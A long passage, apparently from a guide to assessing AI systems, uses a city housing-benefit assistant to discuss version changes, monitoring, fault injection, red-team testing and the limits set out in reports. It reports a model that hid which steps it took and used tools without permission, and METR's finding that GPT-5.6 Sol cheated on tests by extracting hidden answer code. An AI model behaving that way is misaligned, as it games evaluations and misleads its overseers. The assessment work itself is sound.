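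Later updates to the free version of ChatGPT also made the model better in some ways and worse in others. GPT-6 Luna, released in early October, beat GPT-5.6 Luna on nearly all measures of factual accuracy. But 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) reports that the model's score fell from 0.927 to 0.734 on a test of whether a model avoids encouraging emotional dependence in users under 18. On October 29, OpenAI replaced it with a version that flatters less and gives shorter answers, but kept the name GPT-6 Luna. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites OpenAI's safety report, in which the new version had higher factual error rates than the October 7 version on all six measures, though still lower than the August model's. Its score on the company's main set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder set from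 27.2 to 22.8.

Tests before release can catch a mixed result of this kind. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Inc. Russia, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at finishing complex tasks alone, but less honest about which steps it had taken. It also sometimes used outside tools and services without asking permission, even when this was unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release.

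### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

A new model version can have a higher average score and still fail questions that the old version answered correctly. If the old version answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 85, the new version may fail none of the questions the old one got right, or as many as 15 of them. A question-by-question comparison, like the earlier one between system prompts, shows how many.

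In this hypothetical comparison, the city's new release is tested on the same 600 English prompts from March, with the same documents, system prompt and grading standard.

| | New version correct | New version materially wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 584 | 10 | 594 |
| Old version materially wrong | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 586 | 14 | 600 |

The new version fixes two errors and introduces ten. The 588 questions on which the versions agree give no evidence about which is better, so the exact McNemar test uses only the other twelve. If the versions were equally good, each of the twelve would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of two or fewer favoring the new version would be (1 + 12 + 66)/4,096, or about 1.9%. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.04. Fisher's exact test, which compares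 only the totals (6 of 600 with 14 of 600), gives about 0.11, so an assessor who relied on it might dismiss the difference as chance.

The comparison also shows that the error rate rose by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.5 points. The assessor should then read the ten new failures, because they may have a common cause, such as a misunderstanding of how the city counts overtime pay.

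Some of the twelve changes may be random variation between runs. Running the old version on the same prompts again shows how many results change without a version change. These checks require access to the old version, or at least its stored answers, so the assessor should finish them before the supplier switches the old version off.

Equal totals can hide a serious change. A different release might also fail six of the 600 prompts, but none of the six that the old version failed. The McNemar p-value would be 1, because the six fixes and six new errors balance. But if all six new errors are among the dozen prompts that came from students, the new version gets half of the students' questions wrong, up from none. An assessor who looks for such clusters will sometimes find one that arose by chance, so the right response is to write new student questions and test both versions again.

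The grader has to treat both versions alike. The health tests in OpenAI's report can reward long answers for their length, so on one of them OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with new ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change. An error rate copied from last year's report is therefore a weak basis for comparison, and regrading the old answers alongside the new ones is much better.

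### Checking which model a service runs

The city uses its model over the internet and cannot inspect the weights. The service may return a version identifier with each answer. The city should log it, but the identifier is only the supplier's claim, and the log won't show a change in the weights if the supplier keeps the same identifier.

The assessor can get independent evidence by comparing the live service with a record of the assessed version's behaviour. Many short answers at a higher temperature are a better test than one long answer, which can vary slightly even at temperature 0. The short answers also reveal the probabilities of words other than the most likely one. Suppose the assessed version, asked in one word how often a tenant should check her payments, answered "monthly" 80 times in 100 during the original assessment. If the live service now gives that answer 62 times in 100,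 chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 tests. A real check would combine many such prompts and allow for the number of comparisons.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried a more general form of this test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They compared text from 31 commercial services with text from the published weights of four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of the services differed detectably from the published model. Such a difference may come from compression, altered settings or a hidden system prompt. It doesn't show that the answers are worse, but it means the old assessment results may no longer apply.

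If the answers to the probe prompts match, that is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged than a mismatch would be that it has changed. Fine-tuning on tenancy law, for example, might barely change the answers to general prompts, so some probes should cover the subject of the claim. A supplier who knows the probes could also send them to the old model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Probes can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going to a faulty server, 100 probes have a 45% chance of never reaching it. If the service instead keeps each session on one server, as Anthropic's tended to, 100 probes sent in a single session have about a 99% chance of missing it. The assessor should spread the probes over many sessions, times of day and access routes.

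### Ways to manage updates

An operator can pin a model version by asking the supplier for it by its full identifier instead of a label such as "latest". This prevents most surprises, but the serving software can still change, and Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 would all have reached customers who had pinned their version. Pinning also holds back improvements, including safety fixes, and ends when the supplier retires the version.

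Rerunning a fixed suite of prompts after every update allows paired comparisons and quickly shows whether something has broken. But a suite covers only the failures someone thought to include. OpenAI could have rerun its 2025 suite without detecting sycophancy, because the suite did not test for it.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a stricter rule, designed for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and memories. The developer freezes the candidate version before drawing a fresh sample of test cases. On at least one main objective, the candidate's average score must exceed the comparison version's by at least the smallest improvement worth having. On any protected capability, it must not fall below the comparison version's by more than the largest acceptable loss. The candidate must also pass fixed checks, such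 as limits on which tools it may use, however high its scores.

For protected capabilities, Lonkar's rule compares each candidate with a fixed reference version instead of the latest one. If each update were allowed to lose one point against its predecessor, ten updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule. When the developer has to replace the reference, Lonkar requires comparing the old and new references directly and adding up the permitted losses. Lonkar also requires a fresh check of the automated grader for each candidate, because a new writing style may mislead it. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, but nobody has yet shown that the procedure works for a real agent.

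The evidence it requires can take many prompts to gather. Suppose the old and new versions of the housing assistant are equally good and disagree on 2% of questions, as in the comparison above. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the error rate has risen by less than one percentage point, the assessor needs about 1,240 paired prompts, twice as many as in March. A result of "no significant difference" on a small sample does not meet this standard, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

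The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, under a power Congress gave it in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. For a device that uses AI, the plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. For instance, a manufacturer might retrain an image classifier on pictures from a new scanner and release the new version if it meets the plan's accuracy thresholds. A promise to "improve the model over time" would be too vague, because nobody could check whether a given change fell within it.

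This approach suits developers who control their own updates. The city doesn't know what its supplier will change, so it cannot describe the next model in advance. It can still set conditions for accepting it, such as no severe errors in 299 fresh prompts per language and a maximum drop in accuracy.

An assessor can establish that such a procedure exists, that the city followed it for its last three updates, and that someone has the authority to refuse a release. However good the procedure is, the behaviour of a version that doesn't exist yet is "not assessed".

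The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to carry out a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial, an exception that resembles the FDA's plans.

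The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 changed when the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as judging who is eligible for public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An assistant that only explains benefit rules may fall outside the list.

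An assessor can set triggers without waiting for a law. The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School, which assesses AI systems for people learning medicine, limits its findings to the version and configuration it evaluated. AI Assurance Lab's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* lists changes that may require another assessment:

- a new model or system version;
- material changes to prompts, retrieval sources or safety controls;
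- a new purpose, group of learners, clinical field or way of working.

When an applicant fixes a fault and asks for more testing, the lab decides whether the system needs a full reassessment or only a limited one. The housing assessor could make the same distinction. If the supplier changed the model version, the city would repeat the whole test in all five languages, because any answer could have changed. If the supplier only moved the system to another of its data centres, the identity probes and a paired run on a few hundred prompts might be enough.

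### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can reveal unannounced changes and problems that the original tests did not cover. Vadlamani and colleagues separate functional audits, which check whether a system still performs its task, from operational audits, which check the infrastructure around it. An operational audit could have caught Anthropic's misdirected requests, because a log of which server handled each request would have shown them regardless of how the answers looked.

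Many monitoring tools track only the inputs, such as the share of questions on each topic or in each language. This takes little work because nobody has to grade anything, but it cannot establish that performance is unchanged. The overall error rate is an average of the error rates for each kind of question, weighted by how often that kind occurs, and input monitoring tracks only the weights. On the day the city switches to the new release, residents will ask the same questions as the day before, so every chart of the inputs will stay flat while the error rate rises from 1% to 2.3%. The charts would also miss concept shift, such as a new income limit.

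The city therefore has to grade answers from live use. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the correct answers needed for grading may arrive late or never. A housing adviser can usually work out the right answer within minutes if the resident gave all the facts, but otherwise the city may learn of a mistake only when it processes a claim. Automated filters that select conversations for an audit can also introduce errors.

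Suppose an adviser grades 100 randomly chosen answers a week, which takes a little over eight hours, and raises an alarm if four or more are materially wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the adviser would raise a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rose to 2.3%, the chance of an alarm in any week would be only 21%, and the alarm would take about five weeks on average. With 10,000 questions a month, residents would receive about 150 additional wrong answers in that time. The city could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or combine the results of several weeks.

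Running the fixed suite against the live service every night would catch a large change much sooner. Because the questions stay the same, a sustained rise in errors would suggest a change in the system or the rules rather than in what residents ask. The suite can't show how the system handles new kinds of questions, so the city also needs the weekly sample. Complaints, which exposed the faults in Claude Code, are a third source of evidence, but a less reliable one for detecting wrong answers about benefits.

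The city should decide before release who may withdraw a version and how quickly. It also needs the old version to remain available, since the supplier may otherwise have retired it by the time the city wants it back. As Lonkar points out, restoring an earlier configuration does not reverse actions the system has already taken. If the assistant has sent forms with the wrong dates, an adviser will have to contact the affected tenants, and can find them only if the city logged the model version with every answer.

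## Faults, heavy load and hostile use

In the March test, the assessor submitted 600 complete questions one at a time while every component was working. After deployment, residents will make typing errors, the document search will sometimes fail, and a few people may try to make the assistant misbehave.

Typing errors, poor scans and long conversations degrade the input. An assessor can measure how accuracy falls as the input gets worse, and can use records to find how often residents send such input. Failed tools, timeouts and heavy load are faults in the surrounding system. The operator can log how often they occur, and the assessor can multiply that rate by the error rate during a fault. Hostile use has no comparable rate, because an attacker chooses inputs for their effect.

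### Consistency and robustness

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. It uses twelve metrics under four headings drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly). An early version of the study covered 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The published version covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and file handling, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

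An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when it repeats a task under identical conditions. The researchers ran each task five times, calculated the share of successes, p, for each task, and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The score is 1 for a task the agent always completes or always fails, and 0 for one it completes half the time. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 60 of 100 tasks and scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task and, over many runs, scores 0.04. A developer can find the tasks the first agent fails and send them to a person, but cannot do this for the second, which could fail on any task.

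Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tool interfaces, and injected faults. Most models scored close to 1 for format changes and faults, but their robustness to rewording varied widely. Consistency of results was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

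Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from that point. A high reliability score does not imply good performance either. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and one that drops from 40% to 38% accuracy has a higher robustness score (0.95) than one that drops from 90% to 81% (0.90). An assurance report therefore needs to include accuracy figures beside the reliability scores. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare, severe failures.

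For the housing-benefit assistant, the assessor could run the 600 questions five times. If the assistant gets the same six wrong every time, the city may be able to correct the documents it used for those answers. If it gets a different handful wrong in each run, a resident who asks the same question twice may get two different answers.

### Degraded input

To test degraded input, the assessor damages ordinary questions by stated amounts, for example with typing errors in one word in twenty, then one in ten, then one in five. If the city later lets residents upload photographs of letters, the assessor can lower their resolution or add shadow in steps. Using the same questions at every level lets the assessor compare the answers to each question as the damage increases.

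The assessor should count requests for clarification separately from right and wrong answers. An assistant that asks for a clearer photograph has stopped safely, whereas one that reads a rent of 850 as 350 goes on to calculate the benefit from the wrong figure. However, a model may not recognise that it needs to ask. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, warns that AI models cannot robustly detect inputs unlike their training data.

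Rabanser and colleagues reworded the tasks to imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and minor errors, but kept all the information. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost much more on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request leads to only a few valid actions however it is worded, whereas slightly misreading a GAIA question can start the wrong web search and affect every later step. A good result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about another.

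### Long conversations

The March test asked each question in a new session, so it did not measure performance over longer conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving the instructions either in full in one message or in parts over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in parts. The models' best results fell somewhat, but most of the loss came from a wider gap between their best and worst results. The models often guessed at missing details, attempted a full answer too early and then relied on it.

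In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation, attributing the loss to a breakdown in communication between user and model rather than a lack of capability. They reduced the loss significantly by adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. Their argument matters for choosing a repair, but the assessor still has to measure the loss in the system the city will release, whether or not it includes such a component.

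Spreading facts over several messages and having a long conversation are different conditions, and the assessor can test them separately. To test the effect of spreading facts out, the assessor can give the same facts in one, three and six messages. To test the effect of length, the assessor can ask a complete question after 0, 20 and 100 unrelated messages. Once a conversation exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, the software has to drop or shorten part of it, and the resident's income may be lost.

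An operator can also limit the length of conversations. Rabanser and colleagues recount that Microsoft did this in 2023, after its Bing chatbot invented facts and became hostile in long exchanges. If the city ended every session after ten messages, the claim would not need to cover longer ones.

### Injecting faults at stated severities

In fault injection, a tester deliberately causes a fault and records what the system does. Software placed between the model and its tools can delay a tool's response, replace it with an error message or alter its content. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) varies the chance of a fault from 0 to 0.5 in increments of 0.1, using the same set of random seeds for every system it compares. That chance applies to each step that uses a tool, so at 0.1, a task with five such steps has a 41% chance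 of at least one fault. A report that mentions "10% faults" should specify whether it means 10% of tool-using steps or 10% of tasks.

Severity also depends on how long a fault lasts. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of calls, but their test software retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) still failed after all three retries, so the near-perfect scores for fault robustness apply to fairly mild conditions.

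Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested much harsher faults. They based their mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public collections of tool software, and 91% of the mix was permanent faults, which recur however often the agent calls the tool. They ran two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss in three agent frameworks. With these faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

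Yet 95.6% of the smaller model's runs and 91.1% of the larger model's finished, so an operator who tracked only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The larger model showed no clear advantage in coping with faults, although the data could not rule out a modest one. Iannillo and colleagues call their mix of faults a stress profile, rather than an estimate of how often tools fail in everyday use, because people report persistent problems more often than passing ones.

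### Faults without an error message

A tool can also return a wrong result that looks normal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, with a single injected fault in some runs and none in others. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs where the tool worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Telling the models to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair Kraishan tried it on.

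Kraishan also ran the tasks without faults, and two such runs by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a fault-free run. An assessor who expected 100% would have blamed the timeout for mismatches that were mostly ordinary variation between runs. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

Wrong values had little effect on the end state, because an agent that only reads a wrong value may pass the error on to the user without changing anything in its environment. If an assistant only produces answers, the assessor has to grade those answers.

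*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found the same weakness when it tested five agents on 120 scenarios with twelve types of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the worst 77, and in most failures the agent confidently used a wrong tool result. The assessor should also record what each agent saw after the fault. As *SSCBench* (2026) points out, a later tool call may reveal the correct information in one run but not in another, even when both runs have the same fault and outcome.

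### When the document search fails

Suppose the housing assistant's document search fails in 2% of requests, and the assistant then answers from memory and is materially wrong 20% of the time. If its error rate is 1% when the search works, its overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or 1.38%. With 10,000 questions a month, residents would get about 40 wrong answers after failed searches. A test in which the search always works would measure only the 1% rate, however many prompts it contained.

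Before testing the fault, the assessor could only say that it would add at most two points, which would happen if every answer from memory were wrong. If the assessor then switches off the search for 300 questions and 60 answers are wrong, the interval for the error rate for answers from memory runs from about 16% to 25%, and the fault adds roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points.

The 2% has to be a share of requests, not of time. A search that breaks down for 14 hours in a month is down about 2% of the time, but those hours may fall just before a deadline and include 10% of the month's questions. If one answer in five is wrong during those hours, the breakdown adds as much as two percentage points to the month's error rate.

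The city now adds a software rule that refers the resident to an adviser whenever the search reports an error or takes longer than 20 seconds. The assessor tests the new configuration with 300 questions under each condition, with these invented results:

| Condition | Correct | Materially wrong | Referred to an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 297 | 3 | 0 |
| Search delayed by 5 seconds | 297 | 3 | 0 |
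| Search delayed by 30 seconds | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Search returns an error | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Search reports success but returns nothing | 240 | 60 | 0 |
| Three times the usual peak traffic | 267 | 3 | 30 |
| Ten times the usual peak traffic | 89 | 1 | 210 |

The rule makes the assistant stop safely when the search returns an error or takes too long, but not when the search returns an empty result without an error. The city could extend the rule to empty results, but the rule still wouldn't catch searches that return the wrong passages.

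Under heavy load, about 99% of the answers residents receive are still correct, but at ten times the usual peak the assistant refers 70% of residents to an adviser. This is safe only if enough advisers are available, so the report should give the referral rate at each level of load as well as the error rate.

### People who try to make the system fail

A failure rate on a fixed set of hostile attempts does not establish how likely the system is to fail against someone who can learn from each response, change the next attempt and reuse whatever works.

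If the assistant fails on two of 1,000 attempts in a fixed set, it would fail about 0.2% of the time if similar attempts arrived at random. An opponent who finds one of those two attempts can repeat it and may succeed nearly every time. Reweighting the results does not help, because the opponent decides how often each attempt occurs. Even if the assistant had not failed at all, the usual upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate would apply only to attempts drawn in the same way as the first 1,000.

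A fixed test set is still useful for comparing versions and checking that known weaknesses have not returned. The National Academies give testers the job of checking for threats that expert attackers have already found, and call it intractable to test every hidden trigger an adversary might use. Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from their study, so a high robustness score there is not evidence that a system can resist such attacks.

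The assessor can often say more about what a successful attacker could do. The housing assistant can search documents but cannot open a resident's file or change a payment. If the assessor confirms that the assistant's account lacks those permissions, and the access controls are secure, these limits hold even when someone gets the model to ignore its instructions. The National Academies also treat restricting access as the first line of defence, and recommend simulating a successful attack to check that the monitoring software detects it.

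### What a time-limited expert test shows

Experts who attack a system for a set period can adapt as a real opponent would, so they may find failures that a fixed set misses. If they find one, the assessor knows that the failure is possible. If they find none, the result is that a stated team, with stated access and effort, did not find a failure. An invented report might put it this way:

From 20 to 24 April 2026, three testers with experience of attacking language-model systems spent a total of 120 hours testing configuration HB-1. They had the same access as a resident, plus a copy of the system prompt. They tried to get help forging a tenancy agreement and to see other residents' questions, but failed at both.

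Each of these details limits what the result shows. Another team might have different skills, and someone with access to the model's weights could try things that these testers could not. The testers also had only two goals, so their failure to achieve them is no evidence about a third. The 120 hours without success also do not give a probability that the next attacker will fail.

The assessor can make a clean result more informative by planting a known weakness in a separate copy of the system and seeing whether the team finds it. If the team misses it, a clean result on the real system means little. If the team finds it, the city knows the team can find at least that kind of weakness. When a team finds a real failure and the city fixes it, the report should describe both and state whether the team tried again after the fix.

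Expert tests also go out of date. The National Academies expected attacks on AI systems to evolve quickly, as attacks on computer networks had in the early 2000s. The assessor can mark the April team's result as "established" and resistance to people with more time, different access or newer techniques as "not assessed".

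## Writing the limits into the assurance report

By late April, the assessor of the housing-benefit assistant has results for five languages, three versions of the system prompt and a failed document search, plus an account of what three expert attackers tried. The assurance report's readers took no part in this work. They may include a manager deciding on the release and an adviser with Spanish-speaking clients, and both need to know which uses the results support.

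### The contents of a limits statement

A usable limits statement gives the following, in this order:

1. The claim, including the task, users, languages and period it covers.
2. The configuration record and the dates of the tests.
3. The source of the prompts: who wrote or chose them, whether the developer could have seen them beforehand, and what kinds of question they leave out.
4. The results with their uncertainty, separately for each group that the claim covers.
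5. A label for each condition of use: established, argued or not assessed.
6. The assumption behind every "argued" entry, with a check that could show it to be false.
7. The assessor's access to the system, and who chose, paid and could overrule the assessor.
8. The events that end the report's validity.

"Established" does not mean "good". The test with the document search switched off established that the assistant performs badly in that condition.

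If the assessor revised the prompts or grading rules during the assessment, the third part should cover those revisions too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

In the eighth part, the assessor can combine an expiry date with events that end the report's validity sooner: "This report applies until an entry in the configuration record changes, until a housing-benefit rule changes, or until 31 October 2026, whichever comes first." With only a date, the report would still be in force if the supplier replaced the model next week. The date is needed as well because a supplier can change a model without telling anyone, so a report that ended only when the configuration changed might never end. The report should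 also name the person at the city who watches for these events and withdraws it, since readers may keep old copies for years.

Some events affect only part of a report. If the city adds documents about parking permits and one of them turns up in a search about rent, the argument about parking documents fails, but the March results still describe the March collection.

### General disclaimers and missing details

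Many reports contain a sentence such as "Results may not generalise to all conditions of use." This is true of every assessment, so readers learn nothing from it about what a particular one covered. "We tested no questions in Portuguese" is more useful, because the assessor would have to delete it after testing Portuguese. A general disclaimer also casts the same doubt on the 600 English answers as on languages nobody tested.

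Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. Eighteen of them acknowledged limitations, but typically in general terms that did not relate to specific choices of method. A report on Cohere's Aya model was an exception and discussed in detail how far its results carried over between languages. Other information was much rarer:

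- Twelve reports stated any of the assumptions behind their tests.
- Seven gave some information about the assessors' access to the system or their resources, and none of the seven did so comprehensively.
- Three covered how the organisation chose its assessors, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these tended to describe the people hired for comparison with the model instead of the assessors.
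- None stated what would make its findings obsolete.

The researchers scored only what the reports disclosed, so a low score does not mean the tests were poor. Few rules at the time called for more disclosure. Of the 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies they reviewed, only two called for reports to disclose the assessors' access and resources.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, found gaps in more basic information. It used a public tool, built for the project, that collects results from leaderboards, developers and other sources. The tool covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature, was missing. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items in the researchers'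 scheme. The tool draws on existing databases, so some of the missing details may exist in documents that those databases do not cover.

These gaps make disagreements hard to resolve. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Without the settings, a reader cannot tell whether the organisations tested different configurations or one of them made a mistake.

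The name of a test can overstate what it covered. Ghosh and colleagues trace the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the MATH benchmark to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500. That score covers 500 questions at most, but readers associate the name MATH with thousands.

### Five templates compared

Several groups have proposed what an evaluation report should contain. Audit Cards, the template by Staufer and colleagues, is a checklist for evaluations of any kind. STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with 23 experts, covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Evaluation Cards is both a reporting scheme and the working tool that produced the survey above. (An earlier proposal called EvalCards is a separate work.)

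The fourth template is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The International Network's guide still linked to the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the NIST centre responsible for the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

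The fifth is the Validity Case of Mukundan and colleagues, for systems whose outputs affect people's rights or opportunities, such as those used in hiring or healthcare. It is a set of questions that an institution must answer about each claim it relies on.

| Template | What it asks for on limits | What it asks for on the end of validity |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Assumptions, limitations, the assessors' access and resources, conflicts of interest | Criteria for obsolescence; whether and when to repeat the evaluation |
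| STREAM | Exact model version, active safeguards, uncertainty, results under alternative test conditions | No item on expiry |
| Evaluation Cards | Settings needed to reproduce a result, who reported it, whether scores are comparable | An optional field for whether a model or benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Stated uncertainty and suitably qualified claims | No triggers for re-evaluation, according to one public comment |
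| Validity Case | Population, setting, assumptions, and the reliance that the evidence justifies | Changes that require revalidation, and who can suspend use |

The entries for the NIST draft rely on second-hand accounts. Executive Gov describes the draft's guidance on reports, and *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by a small organisation called The Box Commons, criticises the draft for lacking triggers.

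None of the five calls for a label on each condition of use, but an assessor can combine them. Audit Cards covers the assessor's own position most thoroughly, and only the Validity Case makes permitted use part of the result. STREAM usefully prompts evaluators to report what evidence would have falsified their conclusion and whether they wrote this down before testing. The housing assessor, for example, could have recorded on March 6 that a single severe error in English would rule out a release.

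STREAM also covers details that are too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. An assessor could do this with a filter's exact rules if publishing them would help people evade the filter.

### Laboratory reports and levels of assurance

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, has long required their reports to state that the results relate only to the items tested, calibrated or sampled. When a laboratory breaks one steel bar to measure its strength, the result covers that bar and not the rest of the delivery. If the customer picked the bar, the report must also state that the results apply to the sample as received, because the customer may have picked the strongest one.

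For an AI system, the item tested is the configuration. An exact copy of a configuration should behave like the original, apart from variation between runs, which is an advantage over steel, but someone can also change software overnight without leaving any visible sign. The rule about samples still applies, so if the city supplied the 600 questions, the report should state this, since the city might have avoided the difficult ones.

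Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements, accountants can give reasonable assurance or a weaker form called limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and they state the conclusion positively, for example, "In our opinion, fewer than 3% of the assistant's answers to complete English questions are materially wrong." For limited assurance, they do less work and state the conclusion negatively, for example, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that 3% or more of these answers are materially wrong."

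The negative form is easy to misread, because a brief look can find nothing even when there are many faults. The standard therefore requires the report to summarise the work done. An AI assessor can borrow the distinction without claiming to have followed the standard, which has many other requirements. The report still needs the labels for conditions, whatever the level of assurance, because reasonable assurance about a system's answers in English gives no assurance about its answers in Portuguese.

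Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, modelled a report template on accounting practice. In their method, assessors interview everyone from leaders to users, rate the organisation's practices against a matrix, and recommend improvements. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They describe the results as early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems.

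Their method examines how an organisation builds and runs a system as well as the results, but it is not meant to show that good processes cause good results. A limits statement should keep claims about processes separate from claims about results. Evidence that the city reviews every edit to its system prompt supports a claim about the city's procedures, but it cannot replace a measured error rate.

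### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which it declined to endorse its own main measurement, the model's 50% time horizon. This is the estimated time that people would need for tasks the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It does not measure how long the model can run. METR fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If the horizon is two hours, the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

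GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate for the model depended heavily on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

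| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The first and last rows roughly bracket the result that honest attempts would have given, since the model could have solved anywhere from none to all of the same tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts does not solve the problem, because it leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

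The interval of 5 to 40 hours allows for chance but not for the choice of scoring rule, so a reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would think METR knew far more than it did.

METR still drew a conclusion about risk. It does not believe that the model could fully automate AI research and development, or that the model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. In this report's terms, that conclusion is argued, and it assumes that OpenAI's scores were sound and that the model did not break sharply with the trend.

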